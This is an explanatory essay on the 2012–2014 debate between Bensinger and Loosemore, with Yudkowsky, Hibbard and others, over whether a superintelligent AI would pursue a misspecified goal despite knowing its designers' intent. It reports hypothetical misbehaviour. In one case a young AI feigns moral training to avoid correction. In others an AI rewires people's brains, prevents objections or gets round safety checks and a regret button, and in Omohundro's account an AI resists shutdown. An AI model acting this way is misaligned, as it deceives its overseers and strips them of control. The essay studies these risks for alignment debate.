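# Would a superintelligent AI misread its goal? Bensinger's "The genie knows, but doesn't care" and Loosemore's "Maverick Nanny" paper

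## The thought experiments that started the dispute

Many arguments about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) rest on a story in which people give a very capable machine a kind-sounding goal, and the machine reaches it in a way nobody wanted. In the best-known version, a computer told to maximize human pleasure puts everyone on a drip of dopamine, a brain chemical involved in reward. Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher at Wells College, thinks such stories contradict themselves, because a machine capable of that mistake could not be intelligent enough to be dangerous. Rob Bensinger, a writer who has worked in communications for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied in 2013 that a machine may know what people meant and still not be built to act on it. Researchers at MIRI, a nonprofit formerly called the Singularity Institute, wrote most of the stories that Loosemore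 attacks.

In this literature, a superintelligence is a machine far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task. Writers usually describe how one might develop from a seed AI, the first program that people write, which then improves itself until it is much more capable. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, discussed seed AI in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001). Friendly AI is his term for an AI whose goals are reliably good for people.

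Most of the stories also assume that the machine has a utility function: a rule, U, that gives each possible outcome a number, which the machine acts to make as high as it can. Since the machine can seldom be sure what an action will lead to, it multiplies the number for each outcome by the probability of that outcome given the action, and adds up the results:

expected utility of action *a* = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*), summed over the possible outcomes *o*

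The machine then takes the action with the highest total. Suppose U counts smiling faces. A plan with a 50% chance of producing 1,000 smiles and a 50% chance of producing none scores 500, so the machine chooses it over a plan that is certain to produce 400. The calculation does not include the programmers' reasons for counting smiles.

The obvious remedy is to give the machine the instruction "Do What I Mean", which tells it to follow what the speaker intends rather than the literal words or code. Much of the disagreement between Bensinger and Loosemore is about what it would take to build a machine that follows this instruction.

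### Smiling faces

The smiley-face example began as a criticism of a real proposal. In 2001 Bill Hibbard, a scientist at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, suggested in a journal article that intelligent machines should be given emotions instead of laws. Engineers would begin with "relatively simple machines" that learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. They would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more complex machines as the source of their reward, which would be positive when people are happy and negative when they are not.

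In May 2003, Yudkowsky objected on a mailing list that a drug he called euphoride would satisfy such a goal, and so would "quintillions of tiny little micromachined mannequins", a phrase that Hibbard (2003) quoted in his reply. Yudkowsky replaced the mannequins with smiley faces in a book chapter that he circulated as a draft in 2006 and published in 2008. Suppose engineers train a neural network, a program that learns from examples, to tell smiling human faces from frowning ones. The network might well put a tiny picture of a smiley face in the same class as a smiling person. If an AI able to rearrange matter then used the network's output as its goal, it might fill the galaxy with molecular smiley faces.

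*The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (Loosemore, 2014) quotes a fuller account of the mechanism that Yudkowsky gave in 2011. Training draws a boundary around the examples that people labeled "happy". Even a million training examples may include no molecular smiley face, in which case the boundary might not exclude one. An AI that searches for the highest score will look for whatever is easiest to mass-produce inside the boundary. Yudkowsky added that even a perfect boundary, one that excluded every picture and doll, would not fix the design, because the AI would still turn all available matter into as many smiling human faces as it could. This second case matters for the later dispute because the AI makes no error of recognition.

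Hibbard (2006) objected in an email of 5 June 2006 that by the time anyone can build a superintelligence, engineers will also be able to build a recognizer of human happiness that is more accurate than any person and that tiny pictures would certainly not fool. He put the objection more sharply on a web page, *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), where he wrote that Yudkowsky assumes an AI that is intelligent enough to control the galaxy but cannot tell a smiley face from a human one. Hibbard thought the contradiction obvious and attributed it to a taste for drama. Loosemore later called this reaction "quite reasonable".

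Yudkowsky (2006) answered the email the next day. He argued that people measure stupidity by distance from the outcome they had in mind, so a machine that does well by some other measure looks stupid to them. He cited an often-repeated, possibly apocryphal story about a US Army network that was meant to spot camouflaged tanks but had learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones. A network the size of a galaxy could have learned the same thing from the same photographs. He also described how the failure would stay hidden while the AI is young. It cannot yet make molecular smiley faces, so nobody corrects it for counting them as smiles. Once it can make them, correction comes too late, because a vast number of tiny smiles outweighs the programmers' frowns.

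Hibbard pictured a recognizer as good as the superintelligence that uses it, while Yudkowsky pictured a crude one, fixed early inside a system that later outgrows it. Hibbard's 2001 wording fits Yudkowsky's picture better, because it has engineers hard-wire what relatively simple machines have learned. But Hibbard's email pointed to a newer design from 2004, in which the machine would keep learning to recognize people and their happiness, reinforced by agreement from the people it currently recognized. Yudkowsky saw no relevant difference between the two proposals.

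Yudkowsky's email also contained the reply that he developed over the following years. "The AI is not given the code, to look it over", he wrote, because the AI is the code. His June 2008 post *Ghosts in the Machine* used the example of Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. Deep Blue found better moves than its makers could have programmed by hand, but every move still resulted from a chain of causes that started in their code. The 2011 passage applied this to Hibbard. Yudkowsky wrote that even competent programmers slip into imagining an AI as a ghost in the machine, an agent with good sense of its own that receives its code as orders and quietly repairs the mistakes. He thought Do What I Mean had the same problem, because someone has to write it as code and may write it badly. An AI whose goal was the programmers' satisfaction with its code might find it easier to rewire the programmers' brains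 than to improve the code.

Hibbard eventually dropped his 2001 proposal, though he never accepted the smiley-face objection. He told Yudkowsky in 2006 that he had "moved beyond" the hard-wired version, but in 2008 he published a cleaned-up form of the idea, with "long-term life satisfaction" as the thing for the AI to recognize and value. He retracted the proposal in September 2012 in *The Error in My 2001 VisFiles Column* (Hibbard 2012), writing that such an AI would maximize its reinforcement by modifying people to be easier to satisfy. He still called the smiley-face claim an error, and now a moot one. But the fault he conceded is very close to the dopamine drip, and it does not depend on the AI mistaking one thing for another, because an AI could recognize satisfaction perfectly and still find altered people easier to satisfy.

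### The genie and the drip

Genies entered the discussion through Yudkowsky's essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. He imagines a machine, the Outcome Pump, that makes any outcome its user specifies more likely. A man in a wheelchair wants his mother out of a burning building. The pump cannot be given instructions in English, so he defines the goal as increasing her distance from the building's center. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the sky. Had he ruled out explosions, she might have fallen from a window and broken her neck. The pump has no mind, so it did not misunderstand him. Yudkowsky concludes that a wish is safe only with a genie that shares all of the wisher's standards of judgment, since any shorter description leaves something out.

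Muehlhauser and Helm (2012), in *Intelligence Explosion and Machine Ethics*, used the genie to make an argument about moral philosophy. Luke Muehlhauser was then the Singularity Institute's executive director. In their version, an unstoppable genie announces that in fifty years it will ask for a consistent set of moral principles and enforce them throughout the universe forever. They call it a Golem Genie, after the creature of Jewish folklore that in some tales does exactly as told, for example by polishing a dish until it is as thin as paper. If the genie were given hedonistic utilitarianism, the theory that one should maximize pleasure, it would fill the universe with copies of the smallest possible mind, each repeating the most pleasurable experience there is. If it were told to minimize suffering, it would painlessly kill everyone. If it were told to satisfy human desires, it might rewire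 people to want nothing except to lie on the ground.

Muehlhauser and Helm trace these results to two properties of the genie. Its superpower lets it use methods that people would not think of. Its literalness means that it "recognizes only precise specifications of rules and values" and violates what people feel to be common sense. The wording leaves it unclear whether the genie fails to understand common sense or understands it and ignores it, and Loosemore later attacked this passage in particular. Muehlhauser and Helm define intelligence more carefully, as the ability to achieve goals, whatever they are, in a wide variety of environments. Because most readers associate the word with wisdom and good character, they replace "superintelligence" with "machine superoptimizer". Under their definition, a supremely intelligent machine could pursue a goal that any sane person would reject.

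In April 2012 Muehlhauser put the genie thought experiment to Hibbard in a written exchange, published as *Muehlhauser-Hibbard Dialogue on AGI* (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with the general abilities of a person). Hibbard replied that hedonistic utilitarianism is a bad summary of what people value, and that any summary a person could write down would also be inaccurate. He compared the problem to language processing, where linguists spent generations writing rules for computers that worked poorly, and programs that learned statistically from large amounts of real usage did better. He argued that a machine intelligent enough to threaten humanity is intelligent enough to learn human values in the same way. Muehlhauser agreed that such a machine could learn human values, but denied that it would therefore be motivated to do so. He wrote that getting the first superintelligence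 to learn human values and maximize them would be like making the first atomic bomb explode in the shape of an elephant.

The drip reached a general audience later that year, when the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus wrote in a New Yorker article, "Moral Machines", that an all-powerful computer programmed to maximize human pleasure "might consign us all to an intravenous dopamine drip". He added that almost any easy solution leads to a genie that gives people what they asked for and not what they truly desire. Marcus did not arrive at the example independently of MIRI. His sentence about the genie linked to a chapter in *Singularity Hypotheses*, as a LessWrong post titled *"Moral Machines" article in the New Yorker links to SI paper* pointed out. That volume contains Muehlhauser and Helm's chapter, which is very probably the one he linked to. Loosemore's complaint that the scenarios "only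 cite each other for support" is fair in this case. A MIRI question-and-answer page by Muehlhauser gave another variant, in which a superintelligence rewires people to be happiest when "sitting quietly in jars".

### Loosemore's first complaint

Loosemore took up Marcus's example in "The Fallacy of Dumb Superintelligence", an article published in late 2012 on the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a think tank. He argued that a machine that cannot tell the difference between maximizing human pleasure and putting all humans on a dopamine drip will not understand most other subtle things about the world either. It will not know that a million amps through its own circuits would destroy it, or which end of a weapon to point at the enemy, so he concluded that it threatens nobody.

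Hibbard had made much the same point in 2006, but he described a contradiction in the finished machine, between its power and its stupidity. Loosemore added that a seed AI has to go through a long development in which it reasons correctly about hardware, people and its own plans. If it had been this confused all along, he argued, it would never have become powerful. To answer this, a defender of the drip scenario has to explain why the confusion affects the machine's goal but not the rest of its thinking. Bensinger's explanation is that the machine need not be confused at all.

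A disagreement about the word "intelligent" underlies the complaint. Loosemore observes in his 2014 paper that if a person seriously proposed to make everyone happy by rewiring their brains and keeping them in bottles, most people would question that person's sanity, yet Muehlhauser calls a machine that reaches the same conclusion superintelligent. Muehlhauser and Helm use the word only to measure how well a machine achieves its goals. Loosemore thinks they have hijacked the term. Changing the word would not settle the dispute, though, because the danger in the stories comes from what the machine can do, and Loosemore's claim about development applies to that ability whatever it is called.

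The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy has called the same puzzle the "singularity paradox": people fear that superintelligent machines will be too dumb to have common sense. He presents it as a common reason for thinking humanity might be in danger, whereas Loosemore treats the paradox as a reason to dismiss the fear.

Bensinger's reply to the IEET article, "The genie knows, but doesn't care", appeared on LessWrong on 6 September 2013. Loosemore's longer paper followed in 2014, in the proceedings of a spring symposium of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. In it, he also argued that the machines in these stories must trust their own conclusions even against evidence that their reasoning has gone wrong. He predicted that a machine with this flaw would detect it and modify itself "to make itself safe". He later posted a reworded version on LessWrong as *Debunking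 Fallacies in the Theory of AI Motivation*. In its abstract, he claimed only that the machine would become less unstable "and (probably) safer".

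## Bensinger's argument that knowing what we meant is not caring about it

Bensinger opens his post with a parody of Loosemore's reasoning. A narrator summons a superintelligence, wishes for his values to be fulfilled, and soon finds himself sitting in a heap of ashes. He reasons that a machine too stupid to understand him or too weak to grant the wish would not have been a superintelligence. If it hated him, someone must have built it that way, since a mind thrown together by chance would more likely be indifferent, but he knows that nobody did. Having ruled out every explanation he can think of, he concludes that the disaster cannot have happened and that the world is safe.

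By the same reasoning, we could make an AI Friendly just by telling it "Be Friendly". An AI that can't understand the instruction is too dumb to hurt anyone, and one that can understand it should be easy to design to obey.

The narrator mentions indifference only to rule out hatred, and never considers it as an explanation of its own. Bensinger considers the possibility that the machine understands the wish perfectly but doesn't care what the wisher meant by it.

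The machine that "doesn't care" in Bensinger's argument still pursues, as well as it can, exactly the utility function its programmers gave it, but that function doesn't include their intention. In the expected-utility formula, everything the machine learns about people goes into P, its estimate of what each action will lead to, while U, the utility function, stays as the programmers wrote it. Suppose U counts hours of human pleasure. The machine correctly predicts that most people would refuse a dopamine drip, so it can expect resistance if it announces the plan and may decide to keep quiet. But this prediction doesn't lower the score U gives to a world in which everyone is on the drip.

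Bensinger's machine therefore has none of the confusion about pleasure, electric current or weapons that Loosemore described. One commenter on the post went further, claiming that the machine, not the protesting humans, would be right about happiness, because the drip would make them happy once they were on it. In the commenter's view, the humans' mistake was to ask only for happiness when they also valued other things. The commenter wrote that the machine knows this too, and asked, "But what tells it to care?"

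### Three routes and seven objections

The natural answer is that the programmers should tell it to care. Bensinger quotes a commenter who said that if an AI knows what people really mean by "make paperclips", they can program it to make paperclips in the way they mean. He takes this as one of three routes to a Friendly AI:

- Route A: solve the problem of what sentences mean in general, build an AI that follows the real meaning of instructions, and then instruct it to satisfy our preferences.
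- Route B: solve the problem of what preferences are in general, and build an AI that works out what people prefer and satisfies it.
- Route C: work out human preferences in detail and write them into the AI directly.

Route A, Do What I Mean, looks attractive because it seems to leave the hard work to the machine. Bensinger lists seven reasons to doubt that it does.

Two of them, the first and the last, concern timing. Programmers cannot start by telling a seed AI to understand the true meaning of their sentences, because it may not yet be sophisticated enough to understand that instruction. They also cannot ask a superintelligence what code to build it from, because it does not exist yet.

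The second to fifth objections concern meaning itself. There may be no single method for working out what a person means from the state of their brain, in which case "the problem of meaning" is really thousands of separate problems. Understanding what people mean may also require understanding what they value, so teaching an AI to understand "Be Friendly" would be at least as hard as programming Friendliness, with an extra step added. Even if the two problems are separate, meaning could be the messier one, because language evolved recently and is bound up with culture. And even if meaning is the easier one, it could still be extraordinarily hard, because no short list of conditions captures what a human sentence means. Bensinger words these objections as possibilities, and they are guesses about the difficulty of an engineering problem that later progress could overturn.

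Objection six, which does not depend on such guesses, is that an AI might understand a command and still have "a lot of dangerous wiggle room" in how it carries it out. A person who answers a request well relies on goals the speaker never stated. An AI that does not already share those goals may misjudge them, or give them no weight, while doing what was literally asked. Bensinger adds that routes B and C would clearly produce a Friendly AI if they succeeded, but that it is not clear route A would.

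Bensinger concludes that skill with language is not obviously the right target, and that in 2013 it was neither easy nor solved. He does not claim that route B is certainly the best.

### The seed comes first

Bensinger thinks the last of the seven objections causes the most confusion, and he spends much of the post on it. He argues that people who expect the superintelligence to sort out its own goals are confusing it with the seed AI it grew from. The superintelligence might well know how to write a perfect utility function, but by then it already has the goals the seed gave it. The programmers wrote the seed's utility function without fully understanding human values, and their imperfect understanding still shapes the system's actions long after the system understands those values better than they do.

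Bensinger considers whether programmers could instruct the seed to drop its original values once it is clever enough to understand Friendliness, and to rewrite itself to be Friendly. But they would have to code that instruction too, and the seed does not start out understanding the word "Friendliness". The programmers would have to supply criteria that they believe identify Friendliness, and the AI would change itself to fit them. Bensinger writes that if one of these criteria is slightly wrong, "we lose the world."

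Once superintelligent, the AI could even simulate its programmers well enough to know that they would regret the code they wrote. Bensinger argues that this knowledge would not change what the AI does, because knowing the programmers' wishes gives it a reason to act only if its goals already include those wishes. If the programmers knew how to write code that made an AI care about their true intentions and reliably modify itself to fit them better, they would already have solved the problem of Friendliness.

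One commenter objected to this last step, writing that it would still be much easier to program an AI to care about the programmers' intentions than to write those intentions out, so the trick "helps a lot." Another argued that an AI with two goals, to obey "be friendly" and to understand English, would fill in the details of friendliness as its English improved, and that people could test its understanding along the way. These are good points against route C. Bensinger's argument doesn't settle how much work a goal that refers to people's intentions would save, but it does show that somebody has to install such a goal and can't rely on the AI's later knowledge to do it.

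The post also depends on the assumption that an AI would improve itself very quickly. Bensinger had written in the summary that people would intuitively expect an AI smart enough to be dangerous to be smart enough to make itself safe. A commenter disagreed, citing the doctors in Molière's plays, who bled their patients with good intentions. Bensinger agreed, and explained that he had linked the two abilities because, with such fast self-improvement, both would arrive at almost the same time on a human scale.

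Another commenter asked Bensinger whether, if development is slower, people might use an AI that cares only approximately about their intentions to help them design a safer one. Bensinger saw a dilemma in such plans, because an AI weak enough to be safe may be unable to solve the problem, while one strong enough to solve it may be dangerous. The post does not settle the empirical question of whether an AI could be both safe enough and capable enough to help.

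### Why ability might arrive before Friendliness

Bensinger gives three reasons for expecting people to learn how to build a powerful AI before they learn how to build a Friendly one. The first is that far more researchers were working on general AI than on Friendliness, and they might never all notice at once that they should switch.

His second reason is that intelligence is useful for almost any goal, while Friendliness is useful for very few. Short-sighted developers therefore have more reason to pursue intelligence, and a slightly defective attempt at a Friendly AI is more likely to produce intelligence than Friendliness. One commenter replied by citing Peter Kropotkin and Lynn Margulis, who wrote about the value of cooperation in nature. Bensinger answered that Friendliness is a much higher standard than cooperation. People cooperate, but he does not count them as Friendly because he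 expects most of them would do great harm by accident if they had unlimited power.

The third reason is that Bensinger sees no feedback process that would improve an AI's values the way one could improve its programming skill. A program that gets a little better at improving programs can use that gain to get better still, even from a clumsy start. But a half-good AI that edits its own morality, he thinks, is about as likely to end up 40% good as 60% good. He calls Friendliness "an all-or-nothing target", though he said in the comments that an AI that produced a decently enjoyable world, rather than the best possible one, would still be a good result. He worried about whether people could achieve even that.

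Alexander Kruel, a blogger who often criticized MIRI's arguments, attacked the claim that an AI would be highly capable yet lack the goal its designers intended. He pointed out that each generation of software had been better than the last at understanding and doing what people mean. He asked how that progress would lead to a machine that understands people superbly but is catastrophically worse than all its predecessors at doing what they want. To overpower humanity, an AI would have to get a very long series of difficult things right. Kruel thought it unlikely that its designers would succeed at all of those and fail only at the goal.

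A commenter answered with the example of a program that controls a tennis racket. The program calculates the ball's path perfectly, but one wrongly inserted instruction makes it always move the racket out of the way. The mistake is in the programmer's belief about the program, not in the program's calculation.

Bensinger's own answer to Kruel explains how an AI's goal could be wrong when the rest of its thinking is right. If an AI has a false picture of its surroundings, "reality will bite back": its plans fail, and it has a reason to correct the picture. If its goal leaves out human well-being, it gets no similar correction, because plans that ignore people's well-being can succeed by the AI's own measure. Bensinger therefore asked how people could give their morality "teeth".

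Developers can supply some of the missing feedback by testing an AI and changing it when it misbehaves, and Kruel expected them to notice a serious fault in time. Another comment on the post described how this might fail. Suppose people press a reward button whenever a young AI behaves morally. The method seems to work as long as the AI cannot outwit them. As the AI approaches human ability, it has a reason to assure them that the training has made it moral, because they would otherwise correct it. Once it no longer needs their approval, it turns all available matter into reward-button circuitry. The example shows how good behavior in early tests could mislead people, but it doesn't show how often this would happen.

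### Goal X and goal Z

Loosemore joined the discussion, which at times became a personal quarrel, and complained that Bensinger had answered a claim Loosemore never made. He wrote that his target was a "strawman-AI" that could outwit the whole human race and yet think it was making people happy by doing something everyone on the planet objected to. He then restated his argument in a form he thought nobody could misread.

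Loosemore described an AI that says its goal is to bring about a certain class of results, X. It describes X, and people agree that its goal code is consistent with the description. One day the AI reports that the code now calls for an action that violates every feature of X it had listed. Loosemore added that the goal code would obviously contain a check that compared the expected outcome of each action with the verbal description of X. If the two conflicted, the AI would treat the code as defective and shut it down for adjustment. An AI that went ahead anyway would contradict itself. Loosemore stressed that he was not proposing such a machine. He attributed it to people like Muehlhauser, who had suggested on a radio program that a superintelligence might sincerely believe it was making people happy by putting them on a drip.

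Another commenter, not Bensinger, replied that the AI "was never really" aiming at X and had been aiming at Z all along. In this version, the AI might have lied about its goal, been too immature to describe it well, or simplified it because a full description would take days. The programmers approved the code without checking it completely because it was too complicated. When the AI later acts against X, its action fits Z exactly. The commenter adds that a machine cleverer than its makers will find a way around any safety check that blocks Z.

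Loosemore answered that the check was part of X, not a safety device fitted to an unwilling machine, so the AI would want to carry it out as much as it wanted anything else. He also thought the scenario ruled out lying, since the AI was supposed to be sincere. The commenter replied that assuming the AI sincerely has the goal X skips the difficult part, which is "giving the AI that goal in the first place."

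Both were right about the scenario each had in mind, and a third participant explained why by asking where the AI keeps X. If the AI stores X as its current goal and uses the goal code only as a means of reaching it, it will notice that the code produces the wrong results, and a superintelligence will be very good at repairing the code. If the AI's only goal is the one in the code, and the code aims at something other than X, the AI can know everything about its history, including what the programmers were trying to achieve, and still have no reason to go back to X.

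Bensinger's direct reply to Loosemore describes a machine of the second kind. Programmers write a block of code that they hope will maximize human pleasure, but the concept is too complicated for them to get right. They can add a note in the source code that reads "this algorithm is supposed to maximize human pleasure", but the note does not change what the algorithm does.

If someone could write Loosemore's check, it would turn a machine of the second kind into one of the first. A commenter doubted that anyone could write it without solving the original problem, because the AI would need human judgment to tell which inconsistencies matter. He imagined a robot that must fetch a banana from behind some guards. At first it talks to the guards or pays them, when it becomes cleverer it slips past unseen, and when it is given a plasma cannon it shoots them. Its plans change while its goal stays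 the same, so an unexpected plan is not in itself a sign that the code is faulty. A check that stops the robot whenever it tries something new would make it useless, and a more lenient one might let the shooting through. The robot might also treat its goal code as the definition of X, and so never find a conflict between the two.

A check can also fail if it measures the wrong thing. In his story of the Outcome Pump, Yudkowsky included an Emergency Regret Button and gave any future in which the user presses it a huge negative value. A burning beam crushes the user before he can reach the button, so the pump meets its condition that nobody presses it. A check that counts people's objections could fail in the same way, because an AI could prevent the objections instead of the harm. Loosemore intended a check that aims at what people meant, which would not have this flaw, but building one requires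 getting the AI to care about what people meant. Loosemore returned to the idea of such a check in his 2014 paper.

### Instructions in plain English

Phil Goetz, a commenter who wrote that he had decades of experience building AI systems, asked which method of giving an AI its goal would do less damage if it failed. He argued that a formal specification of "make me happy" might work, but that any failure would be catastrophic. An AI that received the request in English would have a milder worst case, closer to Jack Williamson's *With Folded Hands* than to a universe full of paperclips. In Williamson's story, robots protect people so thoroughly that they leave them nothing to do. Goetz thought this was also Loosemore's position, but Loosemore replied that he was "not at all saying that", because his article had only dissected other people's claims and had proposed no motivation system of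 its own.

Bensinger saw no reason why giving an AI its instructions in English would make it safer. The AI still has to turn them into some internal representation, and the programmers have to build the part of it that cares about following them. He argued that after the first stage the process is the same as in route B, where the AI works out people's preferences directly, and that starting from language adds "one more stage at which something can go wrong".

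Goetz answered that "formal" means more than "runs on a computer". A process is formal in his sense if people can predict or limit its results without running it, and he thought that systems designed to allow proofs about their results are brittle. A theorem prover that accepts one contradictory belief can prove any falsehood, whereas human language tolerates many errors. He also claimed that anyone who wants proofs about an AI must give up some of the power of ordinary programming languages, because no single method can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. That claim is too strong because designers need a proof about only one program, which they are free to choose, as another commenter pointed out elsewhere in the discussion.

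Bensinger said Goetz's account of formal systems made sense, but asked how it supported the conclusion that English is safer. The argument does have a gap there, because tolerance of noise helps an AI recover the right meaning from a careless sentence but does not determine what the AI will do with that meaning.

A commenter then tried writing the English instruction as a utility function under which the AI maximizes whatever it currently believes the sentence to mean. He warned that such an AI would have a motive to misunderstand, because it could change its language module until "make everyone happy" meant "set your score to the largest possible number". Another participant replied that the AI would judge this change by its present understanding of the sentence, under which the change achieves nothing. A third recalled that something similar had allegedly happened to Eurisko, an early program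 by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat that could revise its own rules, until Lenat prevented it from changing the part that assigned value.

Goetz also offered people as a counterexample to the worry. He argued that a computer emulation of a human brain would count as an AI, and that humans do not respond to requests in the brittle way MIRI's writers feared. The commenter who answered him agreed that people respond sensibly, but said they do so because they tend to care what the person asking actually wants. Making a program as complicated as a person, he wrote, would not by itself make the program care.

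## Loosemore's argument that such a machine would contradict itself

Loosemore presented *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* at Stanford University in March 2014, about six months after Bensinger's post. He wanted to show that the machine in the drip story could not exist as described, because it would have to know something about itself and act as if it were false. In its strongest form, the argument runs:

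1. A superintelligent AI knows that its own reasoning can fail.
2. Its programmers tell it that the plan to put everyone on a drip is such a failure, and it has overwhelming evidence that they are right.
3. For the disaster to happen, the AI has to answer "I don't care" and carry out the plan anyway.
4. An AI that knows its reasoning can fail, but always acts as if it cannot, contains a contradiction that no coherent superintelligence could tolerate.
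5. The AI will therefore break down before it becomes dangerous, or redesign itself to remove the contradiction.

Loosemore argues that the AI must know it is fallible, for five reasons. Abstract concepts have unclear boundaries, so an AI that reaches a conclusion about "infelicity" may be unable to point to a definite case of it. New information can overturn what it believes. The probabilities it uses may be wrong. Engineers may keep changing its reasoning software, which can have unexpected effects on long or abstract chains of thought. The AI also has to cut its searches short for lack of resources, so its conclusion may depend on where it happened to stop.

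Loosemore calls the "I don't care" behavior the doctrine of logical infallibility, meaning that the AI acts on its conclusions even when it has evidence that its reasoning went wrong. Such an AI may attach a probability to each conclusion, but once it has reached one, nothing in the context makes it go back and check. He contrasts this with real AI developers, who "put sanity checks into their systems all the time". He also repeats his 2012 argument that an AI that ignored overwhelming evidence about the drip had probably ignored such evidence before, and so could hardly have become superintelligent.

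Loosemore is less clear about what happens to the AI next. In one passage of the 2014 paper, it declares itself "logically bankrupt" on its first day and blows a fuse, while in the conclusion it modifies its own design. The LessWrong version makes the second ending more plausible by adding engineers who would recruit the unfinished AI to help redesign itself. The AI would tell them that its reasoning engine was unstable and recommend a different kind of design, in order to avoid instability rather than out of regard for human values.

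### Two kinds of design

Loosemore thinks people find the drip story believable because they picture only one kind of machine, which he calls Canonical Logical AI. Its basic elements are symbols that each stand for something in the world. Logical rules combine the symbols into statements, give each statement a degree of truth, and derive new statements from old ones. The symbols have no inner workings that could make combinations of them behave unpredictably. Another part stores goals as the same kind of statement, breaks them into subgoals, and chooses actions that maximize an explicit utility function.

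The alternative is swarm relaxation intelligence, in which many small elements, which may mean nothing on their own, settle together under many weak constraints. A weak constraint pushes the system toward a result but can be outweighed by others. A person looking around a cluttered room does roughly this, using a huge number of clues at once, with no single clue deciding what they see. Loosemore expects the same process to govern the system's motives, so a great deal of context would affect each decision and no single badly written goal could ruin them all. He finds the idea in connectionism, the study of networks of simple units, and cites a 1986 chapter by McClelland, Rumelhart and Hinton.

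Loosemore then points out that there are "precisely zero" Canonical Logical AIs that function at or near human level, which he considers a poor basis for claims about how such machines will inevitably behave. There are about seven billion swarm relaxation intelligences, namely people. The comparison is a little unfair, since he concedes in the LessWrong version that nobody has built an artificial swarm relaxation intelligence either. If he is right about how human minds work, people do show that general intelligence needs no explicit utility function. But that doesn't make it safe without one, since, as one commenter remarked, some of the seven billion will kill a person who inconveniences them.

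Loosemore expects a Canonical Logical AI to turn itself into a swarm relaxation intelligence and to put its checking code in the most secure part of the new design. He doesn't explain why it would protect that code. A commenter on Loosemore's LessWrong version pointed out that an AI needs some goal to judge which design is "the best". If its goal is fixed, it will pick the design that serves that goal. It might well replace its brittle logic with something more flexible and still pursue the dopamine drip.

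### The checking code

The checking code compares the AI's plans with what its programmers say they intended. Yudkowsky had called such a check "an extremely good idea", but warned that an AI whose goal was its programmers' satisfaction might rewire their brains. Loosemore finds this absurd. He asks why an AI that has to consult its programmers before it acts did not consult them about the rewiring. He accuses Yudkowsky of quietly adding a rule that efficiency outranks everything else, and says that designers could avoid the problem by ranking efficiency low.

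Loosemore and Yudkowsky are describing different machines. Loosemore's check lets people veto any plan, including a plan to alter those people. Yudkowsky's sentence describes an AI that maximizes satisfaction. Raising satisfaction is that AI's whole task, so it isn't skipping a check for the sake of efficiency when it rewires people to be more satisfied. Loosemore's design is better, but it is harder to write than he suggests.

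In the LessWrong discussion, Loosemore described how the veto would work. The AI first checks whether a plan gives people choices or forces something on them. If it involves force, the AI asks a sample of people, and at any hint of an objection it asks everyone, "even if there are 100 billion people on the planet". If even one person objects, the AI forces nobody to go along with the plan. If even experts can't understand the plan, people can refuse it for that reason.

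The commenter who had questioned the redesign asked how programmers would find "forcing people" among the machine's own concepts. The AI's concept might match theirs in many examples but differ in a case that matters, such as manipulating someone using only text. An AI that searched for plans people would approve after an explanation would also tend to find manipulative plans.

Loosemore compares this worry to learning a foreign verb that seems to mean "cook", because people use it for rice, bread and tea, and then discovering that they also use it for carving initials on a tree. He thinks such surprises can't arise between two minds whose concepts consist of many weak links to other concepts. No small group of links makes much difference to the whole, just as no small group of molecules makes much difference to a gas. Manipulation would count as force because it is linked to deception, which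 is linked to harm. He would also monitor the AI's motives from its "baby state" onward, so nobody would have to translate the concepts of a finished and possibly dangerous machine.

This would be a strong reply if Loosemore had shown that such systems arrive at the same concepts as people. He says the absence of nasty surprises can be guaranteed, but concedes that no mathematics explains why these systems work so well. He told another commenter that thousands of constraints would have to fail at once, and independently, before such an AI did something terrible. The commenter answered that thousands of failures always occur, since many people will disagree with any given position. The AI could also consider the constraints against harming people and still find them outweighed by others, as intelligent people who favored forced sterilization did.

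### Anthropomorphism and the "basic AI drives"

Defenders of the drip story often accuse its critics of anthropomorphism, or treating a machine as if it were human. Loosemore denies that he expects machines to think like people and says he holds them only to ordinary standards of logical consistency. Others say he expects machines to share human morals, but he replies that his argument doesn't mention morals. He thinks an AI with any set of values would be inconsistent if it pressed on with a plan while knowing that it makes reasoning errors and having overwhelming evidence that the plan is one of them.

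That answer works only if the drip plan is a reasoning error. The programmers in Loosemore's imagined conversation call it an error because it "conflicts with our intentions", but his reasons for thinking the AI fallible don't show that it is one. Wrong probabilities and interrupted searches can lead an AI to a plan that fails to achieve its goal, whereas the drip achieves the goal as written. His point about unclear concepts comes closest to showing such an error, since an AI that stored its goal as the English word "happiness" would have good reason to question whether a drip counts. That point doesn't apply to an AI whose goal is a formula that measures dopamine.

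Loosemore also uses the argument against Steve Omohundro, whose 2008 paper *The Basic AI Drives* predicted that goal-driven AIs would resist being turned off, copy themselves and acquire resources unless their designers took special precautions. Loosemore thinks that only an AI bound by the doctrine of logical infallibility could pursue efficiency so fanatically. Since the doctrine leads to a contradiction, he declares Omohundro's whole analysis "moot". This doesn't follow, because an AI that doubts its own reasoning still has a use for more computers, if only to check its work, and a reason to resist being turned off, since it couldn't check anything afterwards.

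### Infallible logic or a fixed goal

In *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a comment on the LessWrong version, Furcas agreed that the doctrine is "completely crazy" but denied that Yudkowsky or Muehlhauser believes it. Like Bensinger's AI, the one Furcas describes understands the protests and updates its beliefs but keeps the same goal. It learns that people are very unhappy in the last few seconds before it makes them extremely happy forever, but this has little effect on what it does.

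Loosemore replied that Omohundro had told him at the symposium that the doctrine was implicit in the kinds of AI Omohundro and the others were discussing. Only Loosemore's account of that conversation is available, and Omohundro may have been agreeing to something weaker than the doctrine's name suggests. Loosemore also said that the doctrine was just shorthand for the prediction by Yudkowsky and others that the AI would go ahead with a plan despite massive evidence that the plan is inconsistent with the goal behind it.

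Another participant in *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?* suggested that "goal infallibility" would be a clearer name for the doctrine. An AI programmed to make human brain chemistry match a set of training data might doubt its own logic and take advice on how to do so. But remarks about "true happiness" would be irrelevant to it, because they aren't about brain chemistry. An AI programmed to do whatever its programmers say will make people happy could learn that it had misunderstood them, but no argument would persuade it to listen to the rest of humanity instead.

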